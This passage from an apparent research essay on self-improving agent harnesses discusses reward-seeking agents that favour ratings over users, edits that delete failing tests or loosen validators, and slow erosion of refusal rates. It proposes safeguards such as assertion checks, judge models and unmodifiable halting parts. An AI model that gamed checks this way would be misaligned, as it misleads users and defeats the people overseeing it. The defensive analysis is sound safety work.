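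The experiments with past feedback come closest, because the models seemed to put good ratings ahead of the people they were serving. However, Shao and colleagues wrote those memories by hand to contain that pattern, and the behaviour never appeared without them. The models may instead have been copying an action that had worked before. A further test could separate the two explanations by giving the service agent a case where a refund would clearly lower its rating. An agent acting from habit would still offer the refund, but one pursuing ratings would not.

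Which explanation is right matters for choosing a remedy, though a user may not care, since the refund costs the same either way. Deleting a memory should remove a copied habit, and replacing a selector should undo its effect on refusals. But if an agent had a new goal, it might just find another way to pursue that goal when one was removed.

An agent's "aim" can also mean either what the model tries to do when it reads the goal statement or the result the whole agent tends to produce. A freeze probably protects the model's aim fairly well. But the result, which is what the user receives, also depends on the code that accepts and selects the agent's work, so tool edits can change it even if the model is still trying to do the same thing.

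### Safeguards beyond freezing text

Since a locked grader doesn't prevent fitted edits, someone also has to examine the edits. Yu and colleagues automate part of this with a program that checks that every test assertion in the old version of their harness still exists in the new one. They need this check because the proposer may edit the harness's tests, and the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it. The program catches deleted tests, but not a validator rewritten to accept more.

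A second model can look for subtler problems. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate agent reads each program that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the grader. Programs it flags can't become parents of later ones. Yu and colleagues use a similar judge but don't show it the failures behind an edit, because they found that a judge that sees a real failure can justify any edit that addresses it, and ends up accepting everything. Human reviewers may face the same temptation when an edit comes with a good explanation and a higher score.

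Behavioural tests don't depend on understanding the code. Shao and colleagues tested an agent on a set of harmful requests before and after a whole run. The loop could repeat such a test after each edit and reject versions that refuse less. With 160 requests and a refusal rate near 90%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so an edit that lowers the refusal rate by one point would pass unnoticed. Ten such edits would lower the rate to 80%, and a comparison with the seed would then show a drop of 10 points with a standard error of about 4. The loop should therefore compare each version with both its parent and the seed. It also needs some requests that it never uses for selection, or the harness may come to fit the safety test too.

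Besides refusals, it would be useful to test a coding agent on a task where the best-scoring patch breaks the user's stated limits, and on one where an honest agent would have to report that the tests still fail. Either task would check the selector and the tools together with the model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can halt the rest, which would work even if the model didn't follow its instructions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* similarly keeps every safeguard, including a scan of the agent's attempts for signs of cheating, in parts that the agent can't modify. These limits need deliberate protection because other research is expanding what agents can modify. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM by letting the system rewrite the mechanism that produces its own edits.

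Such a part can stop only what it can detect. One that halts the agent only when the benchmark score falls would not have stopped the hallucination run, which had a perfect score. The part needs evidence other than the score, such as a record of which commands actually ran, kept where the agent can't change it.
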